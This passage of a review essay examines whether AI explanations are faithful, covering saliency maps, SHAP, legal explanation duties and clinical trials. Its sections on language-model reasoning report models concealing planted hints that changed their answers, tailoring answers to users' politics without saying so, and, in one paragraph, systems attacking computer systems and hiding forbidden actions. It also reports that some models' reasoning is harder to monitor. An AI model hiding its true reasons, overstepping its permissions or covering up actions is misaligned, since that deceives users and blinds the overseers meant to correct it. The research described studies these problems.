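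The argument that an incomplete explanation must be partly wrong works well against stand-in models, such as ProPublica's model of COMPAS, the reoffending tool. LIME's formula also becomes a stand-in if somebody applies it to applicants far from the case it was fitted around. But the argument assumes that an explanation is itself a model, which takes in applications and produces scores. A counterfactual explanation, such as "If you had owed £9,500, the bank would have approved the loan", is not a model. If it is true of the network, it contains no error, even though it leaves out too much for anyone to score the next applicant with it.

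Leonelli similarly objects that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation with no formal relationship to the model. This is too strong for SHAP, whose values are calculated from the model's outputs and add up to the score gap by a known rule. The difficulty with SHAP is what people infer from those values. Leonelli's objection to Rudin's remedy is stronger. Nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree, so for systems built around a language model, there may be no readable alternative of the same ability.

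### Maps that ignored the model

Some of the first clear evidence of unfaithful explanations came from image recognition. A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image. It highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most. By 2018, researchers had many ways of making these maps and often judged them by eye. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on the model at all in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

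In the first test, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output end and working back layer by layer, and redrew the maps at each stage. This destroyed what the network had learned, so a map that explains that learning should change a great deal. In the second test, they shuffled the labels on the training images, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled "shirt", and trained networks on the shuffled data to more than 95% accuracy. The networks could reach that accuracy only by memorising, and on new images they did no better than guessing. A map that looks the same for a network trained on real labels and one trained on shuffled labels cannot be explaining the link between pictures and labels.

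Two of the methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, failed. Their maps barely changed no matter how much of the network the researchers randomised, and the maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple, untrained program that traces outlines. GradCAM passed, and so did plain gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel.

In maps from two other methods, Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input, the bird in the test picture remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, so a viewer could easily have taken the maps for sound explanations. However, the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, soon bore no relation to the original ones.

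These networks were small or are now outdated, and later work narrowed the finding. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reran the first test on eight methods and found that all those that leave the gradients unmodified respond to random weights. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) altered two existing methods so that the outline of the input mostly disappeared from the map once the weights were random. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the test on its own image model and took the low similarity between the maps before and after randomization as a sign that the maps show what the model sees.

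The test is weak support for that conclusion, because arbitrary noise that happened to change with the weights would also pass. Failing the test is a good reason to reject a method, but passing it shows only that the map is related to the model in some way. A regulator could still easily require the test, and two widely used methods would have failed it.

### Methods that disagree with each other

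Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same prediction, and the results can conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. One described a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

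The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. One held records of 4,937 defendants, each with seven inputs and a COMPAS rating. When the methods explained a neural network trained on those records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in broadly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, and more still on news stories, where most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position.

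The strongest and weakest agreement between explanation methods both occurred on photographs. LIME and SHAP, which divided each picture into regions, shared 95% of their top regions, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. The pixel rankings of two gradient methods had a correlation of 0.001.

In a follow-up, about 25 researchers and engineers compared pairs of explanations for the same defendant. In 68% of their answers, they judged that the two mostly or completely disagreed. The team had picked the examples to show various levels of agreement, so this figure does not measure how often methods disagree in practice. In 86% of responses, participants either resolved the conflict with an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve it.

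Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, and much of the conflict arises because they define "important" differently. A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to an input, while gradient-times-input multiplies that sensitivity by the input's value. An applicant with no late payments therefore gets zero for late payments under the second method, no matter how much one would count against them. Krishna and colleagues found that methods with similar formulas consistently agreed, and that methods disagreed even about logistic regression, a simple model whose coefficients anyone can read.

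An applicant has little reason to care where the ambiguity comes from. The lender's choice of method can determine which reasons appear in the letter, even if the lender chooses the method in good faith.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more. Developers could then set the level of disagreement as they set other features of a model. This would spare them some confusion but do little to make the explanations more faithful to the model. Two methods can produce the same misleading numbers, as they would if each split the credit equally between the two factors under both of the lender's rules above.

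### Faithful by which test?

Researchers have proposed many ways to measure how faithful an explanation is, which could be used to choose the most faithful one. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three well-known measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. *Sufficiency* measures whether the output stays the same when only the inputs named in the explanation are kept. *Comprehensiveness* measures whether the output changes sharply when those inputs are removed. *Infidelity* measures how well the explanation's numbers predict the change in score when the inputs change.

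A slightly longer lending rule shows how the first two come apart. The lender refuses anyone who has both a short credit history and high debts, and also anyone who has both late payments and an unstable job. An applicant has all four problems. Consider two possible letters:

| Reasons in the letter | Would these alone have caused the refusal? | Would fixing both have secured the loan? |
|---|---|---|
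| Short history, high debts | Yes | No |
| High debts, late payments | No | Yes |

The first letter scores better on sufficiency and the second on comprehensiveness. An applicant who wants to reapply needs the second letter, because someone who fixed only the two problems in the first would be refused again. An applicant who wants to argue that a short history and high debts do not justify a refusal would prefer the first letter.

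Shanklin and colleagues express eight published measures of faithfulness in a common form and find that they differ in the claim an explanation is taken to make, the comparisons used to check it, and the way the results are combined. They conclude that faithfulness is a real but incomplete requirement, and that no experiment can discover the one correct measure. Once someone specifies the claim, whether it is true has a definite answer.

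A law that required "faithful" explanations without specifying a measure of faithfulness would let the deployer choose one. Any rating of a method's faithfulness must also state which measure it uses. Sovrano and colleagues gave SHAP the maximum score for faithfulness in their comparison of methods for the AI Act, but SHAP cannot achieve that score on every measure.

### What an attribution cannot reveal about small changes

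SHAP's supporters often cite its mathematical guarantees, but Bilodeau and colleagues prove that these guarantees also impose a limitation. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. *Completeness* means that the numbers assigned to the inputs add up to the difference between the case's output and the average reference output. *Linearity* means that if a model adds up a separate contribution from each input, every input gets the number it would get if its contribution were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from the reference case to the real one.

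Suppose the applicant wants to know whether earning a little more would raise their score. Imagine first a network that uses only income, and whose score rises with income around £30,000. By completeness, the number for income must be the applicant's score minus the average, or 0.46 − 0.60 = −0.14.

A second network could also give the applicant 0.46, but with a score that falls as income rises around £30,000. Its designer can freely choose the scores for people on very different incomes, and so can make the average 0.60 again, which gives income the same −0.14. The two explanations are identical, even though a pay rise would raise the applicant's score in the first network and lower it in the second. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs, because the designer can choose two networks that ignore every input except one.

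The theorem limits how well any rule can tell from the attribution whether the score rises or falls. The rule's worst success rate among models where the score rises and its worst among models where it falls add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin already achieves this, with a success rate of ½ in each case.

The proof makes two assumptions:

- The input can vary around the applicant's value, and some of the reference cases lie outside that range. A single training example outside it is enough.
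- The family of possible models is flexible enough to change its behaviour far from the applicant while leaving it alone nearby. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Linear models do not, and attributions describe them correctly.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions could be more reliable on real networks than on the ones in the proof. The researchers tested this on eight datasets, including one about credit approval. They trained ten networks on each dataset and took 20 cases. They used the attributions to predict whether the output was sensitive to an input and which direction of change would raise it. They checked these predictions by moving one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and rerunning the network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as chance in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on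 tables of data, the kind that lenders hold, but no method reliably beat chance on images.

This is strong evidence against using SHAP to advise applicants on what to change, but weaker evidence against using it to list the principal reasons for a refusal. Those reasons can concern how the applicant compares with others, and SHAP correctly divides up the gap from the reference cases. Regulation B does not require the lender to predict what a small change would do. But many applicants will read "high debts" as a hint to pay some off, and the SHAP value behind that reason does not guarantee that this would help.

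The experiment also suggests the best reply, which is that a bank can rerun its model to find the right answers, as the researchers did with their network. In one of their examples, with ten inputs and a limit on how sharply the output can change, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a real response more than 90% of the time without ever reporting a false one. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that the goals of explanation are achievable if people first define exactly what they want to know and then test for it directly. The theorem therefore supports banning certain inferences from certain methods, but gives no reason to drop the duty to explain.

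### Why a complete explanation cannot always be short

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that when a model performs a complex task well, no present or future method can produce an explanation of it that is both short enough to read and completely faithful.

The first is the model's *log-perplexity*, which is lower when the model gives the right output a higher probability. A right output scores 1 bit if the model gave it a probability of ½, and 10 bits if the model gave it 1/1,024. Good models have a low average. The second is the *conditional complexity* of the right output, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it from the input. The third is the length of the explanation. Suzuki and Wang call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate, to any desired precision, the probability that the model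 gives to every possible output.

The proof works by turning the explanation into part of a program that produces the right output:

1. Use the explanation to recalculate the model's probabilities for the input.
2. Lay the possible outputs end to end along a line from 0 to 1, giving each a stretch as long as its probability.
3. Identify the right output by naming a point inside its stretch. Long stretches need few digits, so the cost is roughly the output's log-perplexity.
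4. Add a fixed decoding program that reads the point and prints the output.

Together, these pieces form a program that produces the right output from the input. By definition, no such program can be shorter than the output's conditional complexity. Averaging over all the cases that the model meets gives the result:

**average log-perplexity + average explanation length ≥ average conditional complexity − small terms**

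The small terms are a constant that is the same for every model and a correction that grows only logarithmically with the explanation's length.

Suppose the right outputs are detailed images with an average complexity of 1,000,000 bits, and a good image generator has an average log-perplexity of 200,000 bits. A complete explanation of its behaviour on one request must then be about 800,000 bits long, or some 25,000 words of plain English. The network's weights are a longer explanation, but even a model with 7 billion weights, which is tiny by 2026 standards, comes to 28 billion bits after heavy compression. A person reading day and night gets through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the weights would take about seven years.

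The limit requires a long explanation when outputs are complex and the model still predicts them well. By contrast, a record of coin tosses is complex, but even the best model predicts the tosses poorly, so log-perplexity rises along with complexity and the explanation can stay short. Nobody can calculate how often outputs are both complex and well predicted, because no general procedure exists for finding the shortest program. Suzuki and Wang consider it plausible that tasks such as writing text meet both conditions, since programs wrote poorly until large language models arrived.

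The limit rules out almost no explanations of a loan decision. The right output is either "approve" or "refuse", and a program that prints one of those words is only a few bytes long, whoever the applicant is. The right-hand side of the inequality therefore never exceeds a small constant, and an explanation of any length satisfies it. The same is true of a hiring system that accepts or rejects candidates and a scan reader that answers yes or no. A lender's decisions on a million applicants, treated as one output, could be complex enough for the limit to matter, but a refused applicant doesn't need an explanation of the other applicants' decisions.

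Even for chatbots and image generators, the theorem rules out explanations that are both complete and short, which the law seldom requires. The ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* rejected step-by-step descriptions, and the AI Act's technical file need not be short, though Sovrano and colleagues do expect it to be complete. Suzuki and Wang themselves advise explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, and designing regulation on the assumption that explanations will always be incomplete. This advice gives little support to opponents of all explanation duties.

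### Partial explanations that are true

An incomplete explanation can still be useful, as most of physics shows. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, yet it predicts the pressure in a car tyre well. LIME's formula is the same type of simplification, since it is false of the network as a whole but can be accurate for inputs close to one applicant's.

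Engineers know from experiments that the gas law becomes inaccurate when a gas is close to turning liquid, so they know when not to use it. But a refusal letter based on LIME would not normally state how far from the applicant's figures the formula holds, and the applicant cannot run the network to find out. To deserve the same trust as the gas law, the explanation would have to state that range, and somebody with access to the network would have to check it.

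Counterfactual explanations are easier to defend because they omit facts without simplifying the ones they include, but they can still mislead. Suppose that the applicant's postcode accounts for most of the low score, but that the applicant would still have passed with debts of no more than £9,500. A letter that mentions only the debts is accurate but hides the postcode's influence. The reply from partial truth therefore shows that an incomplete explanation can be honest, but it doesn't show which facts the bank may omit. Regulation B addresses this directly by forbidding lenders to omit a principal reason. A bank can test its letter against that rule before sending it by rerunning the network with a different postcode, and a regulator with access to the network can repeat the test.

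## Can language models give true reasons for their answers?

A bank that scores applicants with a neural network needs a separate method, such as SHAP, to find the reasons for a score. If the bank uses a language model instead, it can ask the model for reasons. A language model is a neural network that continues a piece of text, and modern chatbots are built on them. Given the loan application and a request for a decision with reasons, the model might reply that debts of £12,000 are too high for an income of £30,000. Nothing in this process checks the stated reasons against what the network computed, even though they are in fluent English, fit the applicant's case and seem to satisfy a duty to explain at almost no cost to the bank.

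### Reasoning before the answer, justification after it

A language model writes text one piece at a time and can do only a limited amount of computation for each piece. When it reasons in writing, each intermediate result becomes part of the input for the next step. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it to the working that people jot down for a hard maths problem.

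A language model's justification comes after its answer, so the justification cannot have caused the answer. While writing it, the model can draw on some internal results from earlier steps, but its training mostly rewards text that people find convincing, whether or not the text matches those results.

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is more likely to give the true reasons than an explanation written afterwards, because it can affect the answer. However, information in the prompt can influence the answer without appearing in the reasoning. For example, an applicant's postcode might tip a decision even though the model's reasoning mentions only debt. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes earlier experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changed. How much it changed depended heavily on the task.

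### Planting a hint

Researchers usually don't know which factors produced an answer, so they add one themselves:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. They check whether its written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

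If a hint changes a model's answer but the model's reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out part of why the model gave that answer. Turpin and colleagues used planted cues in 2023 to show that this happens systematically. In 2025, Anthropic tested two reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Young reports that the test used six types of hint on exam questions and graduate-level science questions. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity did not explain the omissions.

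Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. In 10,276 cases a hint changed the answer, and the reasoning acknowledged it in 69.7% of them. The rates ran from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size made little difference, but the type of hint mattered a lot:

| Hint | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
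|---|---|
| The answer the model supposedly gave before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without authorisation | 79.4% |

These rates depend on the details of the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's version, nearly double Anthropic's figure. Young's hints were more explicit, DeepSeek-R1 may have changed between the tests, and the language model that judged the reasoning may have applied a looser standard. A second way of judging the same cases raised the overall rate to 82.6% and Qwen3.5-27B's rate from 68.3% to 98.9%. A law that set a minimum rate would therefore have to specify the hints and the method of judging. Even at 82.6%, the reasoning omits the deciding factor in about one case in six.

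A high score does not prove the reasoning is complete, because the test covers only the factors researchers plant. Young cites a study that found DeepSeek-R1's reasoning acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

### What reaches the applicant

A refused applicant would normally see only the final answer, not the model's reasoning. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched both the reasoning and the final answers for words connected with the hint, such as "professor". In 55.4% of the 10,506 cases where the answer matched a misleading hint, such words appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer. In another 11.8%, they appeared in neither. In an extreme case, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, used such words in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its 819 final answers.

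Keyword searches are imprecise because a word like "consistent" can appear for other reasons. Young also instructed the models to select exactly one answer, so a short answer that doesn't mention the hint may be incomplete without being false. The finding matters most to a bank that plans to paste the model's answer into a letter. The bank may not have the model's full reasoning, because several vendors of leading models show customers only a summary.

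### Newer models and more realistic cues

Banks and employers would often have a language model look up files, so the deciding factor could be in a document rather than in the question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, tested such cases on 15 open-weight models, the largest with 1.6 trillion weights. In one scenario, a user asked about a county-board vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Evidence of the user's politics appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result, and either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails. Among the answers that sided with the user, the researchers counted how often the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

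For every model, this share was lower when the evidence came through a tool or when the model had to infer the user's views from raw material. The gap between evidence in the user's message and evidence from a tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap. Some answers probably matched the user's views by coincidence, although the researchers reduced this problem by excluding cases where the model took a firm position without any cue.

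The most advanced models may be getting harder to check by reading their written reasoning. That reasoning can explain less of an answer when the model works out more of it without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

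*CRoS* (2026) presents a training method that makes models' reasoning both more faithful and more accurate. The paper measures faithfulness with hints that lead a model from a right answer to a wrong one. Like Young's, its results therefore cover only the kinds of influence the researchers planted.

### Reasons for any decision

The factors that models omit from their explanations can include prejudice. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) reports that Turpin and colleagues found that models often gave answers based on a stereotype and justified them on other grounds. Veldanda also asked whether models justify the same decision equally well for different people.

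The study used 80 scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. Each came in two versions that differed only in a name or another sign of the person's gender, race, age or religion. The scenario stated the decision, and five models had to justify it.

Veldanda found statistically significant gaps on all eight measures, including length, tone and reading level. These gaps are weaker evidence than they seem, because the test ignored their direction. Any two texts differ a little in length, so almost any change of name would have produced a significant gap.

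The direction of the gaps varied. Justifications for Muslim applicants were on average 14 words shorter than those for Christian applicants and contained about 1.5 fewer distinct reasons, though this comparison is based on only eight scenarios. Women received about 17 more words than men, and the average difference between racial minorities and white applicants was about two words. The size of the gap depended more on the model. Qwen3 32B had an average gap of 74 words, against 12.6 for LLaMA 3.3 70B, and sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for the other. Telling two of the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to treat everyone with equal detail and respect, did not significantly narrow the gaps in length or tone.

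A more basic problem is that the models in the study were justifying decisions they had not made. Veldanda also had them justify the opposite decision on the same facts, and they wrote reasons for both. A bank could use a model this way to get a respectable letter for any decision, including one made by a prejudiced manager.

If a law requires only that an explanation exist, a language model can satisfy it without telling the applicant anything true about the decision. Veldanda warns that an organisation could technically comply with the AI Act in this way while giving some groups worse explanations. The objection is weaker against Regulation B and the GDPR as the CJEU reads it, since both require the real reasons. A bank or regulator can check a letter against either standard by rerunning the language model with a different postcode or name, as it could with the scoring network. The check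 may take many runs, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt.

Good explanations would not prove that the decisions were fair either, so a regulator that wants fair outcomes has to measure them directly. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, trained a model to predict which human-rights articles a case involved and added a penalty meant to reduce stereotyping. The penalty made the model's SHAP explanations less faithful on one measure but left the differences between demographic groups unchanged.

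### Reading the network itself

Researchers can also study the network directly instead of relying on the model's own account, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. Individual neurons, the small units described earlier, are the obvious place to start, but for years they seemed impossible to interpret. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), recalls that a 2023 Anthropic study of a small language model rated how well people could interpret its neurons, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

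Many researchers concluded that networks use the same neuron to represent unrelated concepts, so they trained a second network to separate the concepts and studied that network instead. The second network only approximates the first, so it raises the same doubts about faithfulness as other stand-in models.

Several findings from 2026 suggest that a second network may not be needed to explain a language model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that tracing a computation through the original neurons takes no more parts than tracing it through the concepts that a second network extracts. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, then examined Qwen3-32B in an essay presented as a working hypothesis, treating each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate units. Roughly 90% of these units had one main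 job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how much weak activity one counts and on what one regards as a single job. The cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars have in common, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B was active for two unrelated topics, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it made the word "John" more likely. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

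Understanding individual neurons is still far from understanding what they do together. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the largest model needed 21.5% of its neurons and the smallest needed 37.9%, but the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons for each piece of text. *Media Monitor* also reports two sceptical responses to Cammarata. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Cammarata and Hilton could both be right, since most neurons could have a clear function while almost nobody knows how they combine to produce an answer.

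Patients and courts cannot yet use these findings as reasons. Suppose a hospital's language model advises against an operation. A list of active neurons might include some for kidneys, old age and risk. The patient wants to know whether their age changed the advice, and a court might need to decide whether that was lawful. To answer them, someone would have to condense the activity of thousands of neurons, over hundreds of words, into a sentence or two, and that summary could be as unfaithful as any other explanation.

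Auditors can already make some use of neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used them to help find behaviours that developers had hidden in test models. Neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the job. The largest research teams have turned towards practical uses like these. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, and Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic. For now, this work is more useful for informing regulators than for explaining a decision to an applicant.

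### Would a legal duty make advanced AI safer?

Some people who support an explanation requirement worry more about humans losing control of advanced AI than about the loan applicant. They argue that the requirement would make opaque systems more expensive for developers, who would then have a reason to choose designs that people can understand. It would be easier to find out whether a system with such a design was deceiving its users or pursuing a harmful goal.

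Recent events give this argument some support. Hashim describes a report in The Information that OpenAI built Astra with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that if the report is true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Lindsey writes that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" at the time. A legal duty could discourage developers from giving up readable reasoning for better performance.

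A stricter duty to explain would stop more useful work. If Hilton's estimate is even roughly right, a law that required a full understanding of every advanced model would ban all of them, including those that help doctors and scientists. A looser law might achieve little. If inspectors judged a system by its explanations, developers would have an incentive to train it to write ones that inspectors like. Young suggests that something similar may already happen by accident, because training that rewards only the final answer may teach models to leave suspicious-looking hints out of that answer. This is a hypothesis, but a law that rewarded plausible text would strengthen the same incentive.

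A regulator could check a model's stated reasons with tests that the model cannot pass just by writing fluently, such as planting hints that the developer has not seen, changing inputs or inspecting the network. This would require providers to open their systems to inspection. It could reduce the risk of losing control of AI systems without requiring a bank to write to customers explaining its decisions.

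## Do explanations help professionals decide better with AI?

A regulator can rerun a model thousands of times, but a doctor or loan officer usually has one case, one output and a few minutes. Under Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act, they are still expected to interpret the output correctly and override it when necessary. Supporters of giving them explanations assume that people who see the reasons for advice will accept it when it is good and reject it when it is bad. Researchers can test this without first settling whether the explanation is faithful. They give some people the AI's advice alone and others the same advice with an explanation, then count how many decisions each group gets right.

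### Most of the benefit comes from the advice

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled experiments from 27 articles in which people sorted cases into categories. People who had AI advice with explanations did better than people who had no help by 0.52 standard deviations, enough to lift an average participant to about the 70th percentile of the unaided group. They did better than people who had AI advice without explanations by only 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16), which would lift an average participant to about the 54th percentile of that group.

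Even the gap of 0.09 may be an overestimate. It was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias but 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in those with the lowest. The type of explanation made no significant difference. The gap was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Haag measured only accuracy, so the figures don't reflect any other benefits, such as faster decisions.

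Studies of clinicians have similarly mixed results. In their review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. Only two of the review's 45 studies took place in real clinics, and most of the others used surveys or simulations.

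*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with its predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the model. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. Explanations helped more in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, where they raised the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on melanomas and on other lesions.) Accuracy improved for 34 of the dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

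People's opinions of explanations are a poor guide to whether the explanations work, so a regulator who relied on user satisfaction could approve explanations that don't improve decisions. The imaging review also describes an experiment in which 118 non-experts understood, trusted and liked counterfactual explanations more than two alternatives, including LIME. In Haag's analysis, however, counterfactuals did not improve accuracy. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinicians diagnosing genetic syndromes from photographs found AI support with heat maps useful, especially when it matched their own reasoning, but it had little effect on their diagnoses.

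### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

The explanations in most of these studies were charts or heat maps. A language model can instead justify its diagnosis in words, and Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether this works better. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI support. The others saw output from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

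Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors spot and correct the model's mistakes.

Their figures only weakly support that conclusion. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made its diagnoses more accurate (80% compared with 75%), so the radiologists in that group had better advice to follow. Their advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this statistically. But when the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. That comparison excluded the cases in which AI support could have mattered most.

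Seeing the AI's full reasoning did little to help radiologists reject wrong diagnoses. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, they adopted the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with the full reasoning and 30.6% of the time with only the bare output. When the diagnosis was right but the reasoning was wrong, they followed the diagnosis 94.0% of the time, slightly more often than when both were right. They may have recognised the correct diagnosis from their own knowledge, but they do not seem to have used the reasoning to judge it.

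The list of five diagnoses did the most harm. Radiologists who saw it adopted its first choice 80% of the time when both that choice and its justification were wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options discourages doctors from thinking of others. Doctors commonly work with such lists, so a regulator might easily have assumed this format was the safest.

### A model that diagnosed pneumonia from old age

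The model in the radiology experiment made its own mistakes, but for *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) built models with known faults to see whether explanations would reveal the faults. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with test results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

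Each clinician first saw two cases without AI, and average accuracy on these was 73.0%. The clinicians then saw six cases with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly chose about half the clinicians to see a heat map with each prediction.

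| Model | Change in accuracy, prediction only | Change in accuracy, prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model, but this gain was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so a useful benefit remains possible. But even with a gain of 7.2 points, clinicians would have done worse with the biased model than with no AI.

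Unlike the maps in the 2018 sanity checks, these heat maps showed what the model relied on. e-HAIL's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows a patient without pneumonia whose map highlighted bone density, a sign of age, outside the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. More faithful explanations would not have solved this problem, because the map already showed the fault. A sentence saying that the model relied on the patient's age might have worked better, but the trial did not test one.

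### Where a model looked, and what it found there

Two well-known critiques of explainable AI in medicine appeared in 2021, before most of this evidence. One, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021), argues that current methods are unlikely to help anyone decide about an individual patient. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but not what in those parts mattered or whether the model should have used it.

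Suppose a heat map highlights the lower part of one lung, where the doctor sees a cloudy patch that could be pneumonia. The doctor will naturally assume that the model responded to the patch, but it could equally have responded to the edge of the heart or to an image fault in the same area. The map would look the same in each case, so the doctor has to guess, and people tend to guess that a model reasons as they do. The map is therefore most reassuring when the doctor already agrees with the model and needs the map least.

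In Jabbour's trial, some maps highlighted places that had nothing to do with the disease, and clinicians still followed the advice even though there was no charitable way to interpret those maps. The problem can therefore start earlier than Ghassemi and colleagues suggest, when users don't treat the map as evidence about the model at all.

Ghassemi had also studied how doctors respond to advice labelled as coming from an AI. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report of a 2020 talk, experts rated such advice as less reliable than advice from a person, but it influenced their decisions just as much. Ghassemi wanted doctors to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because its training data contained few patients like the one they are treating.

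### Understanding that isn't

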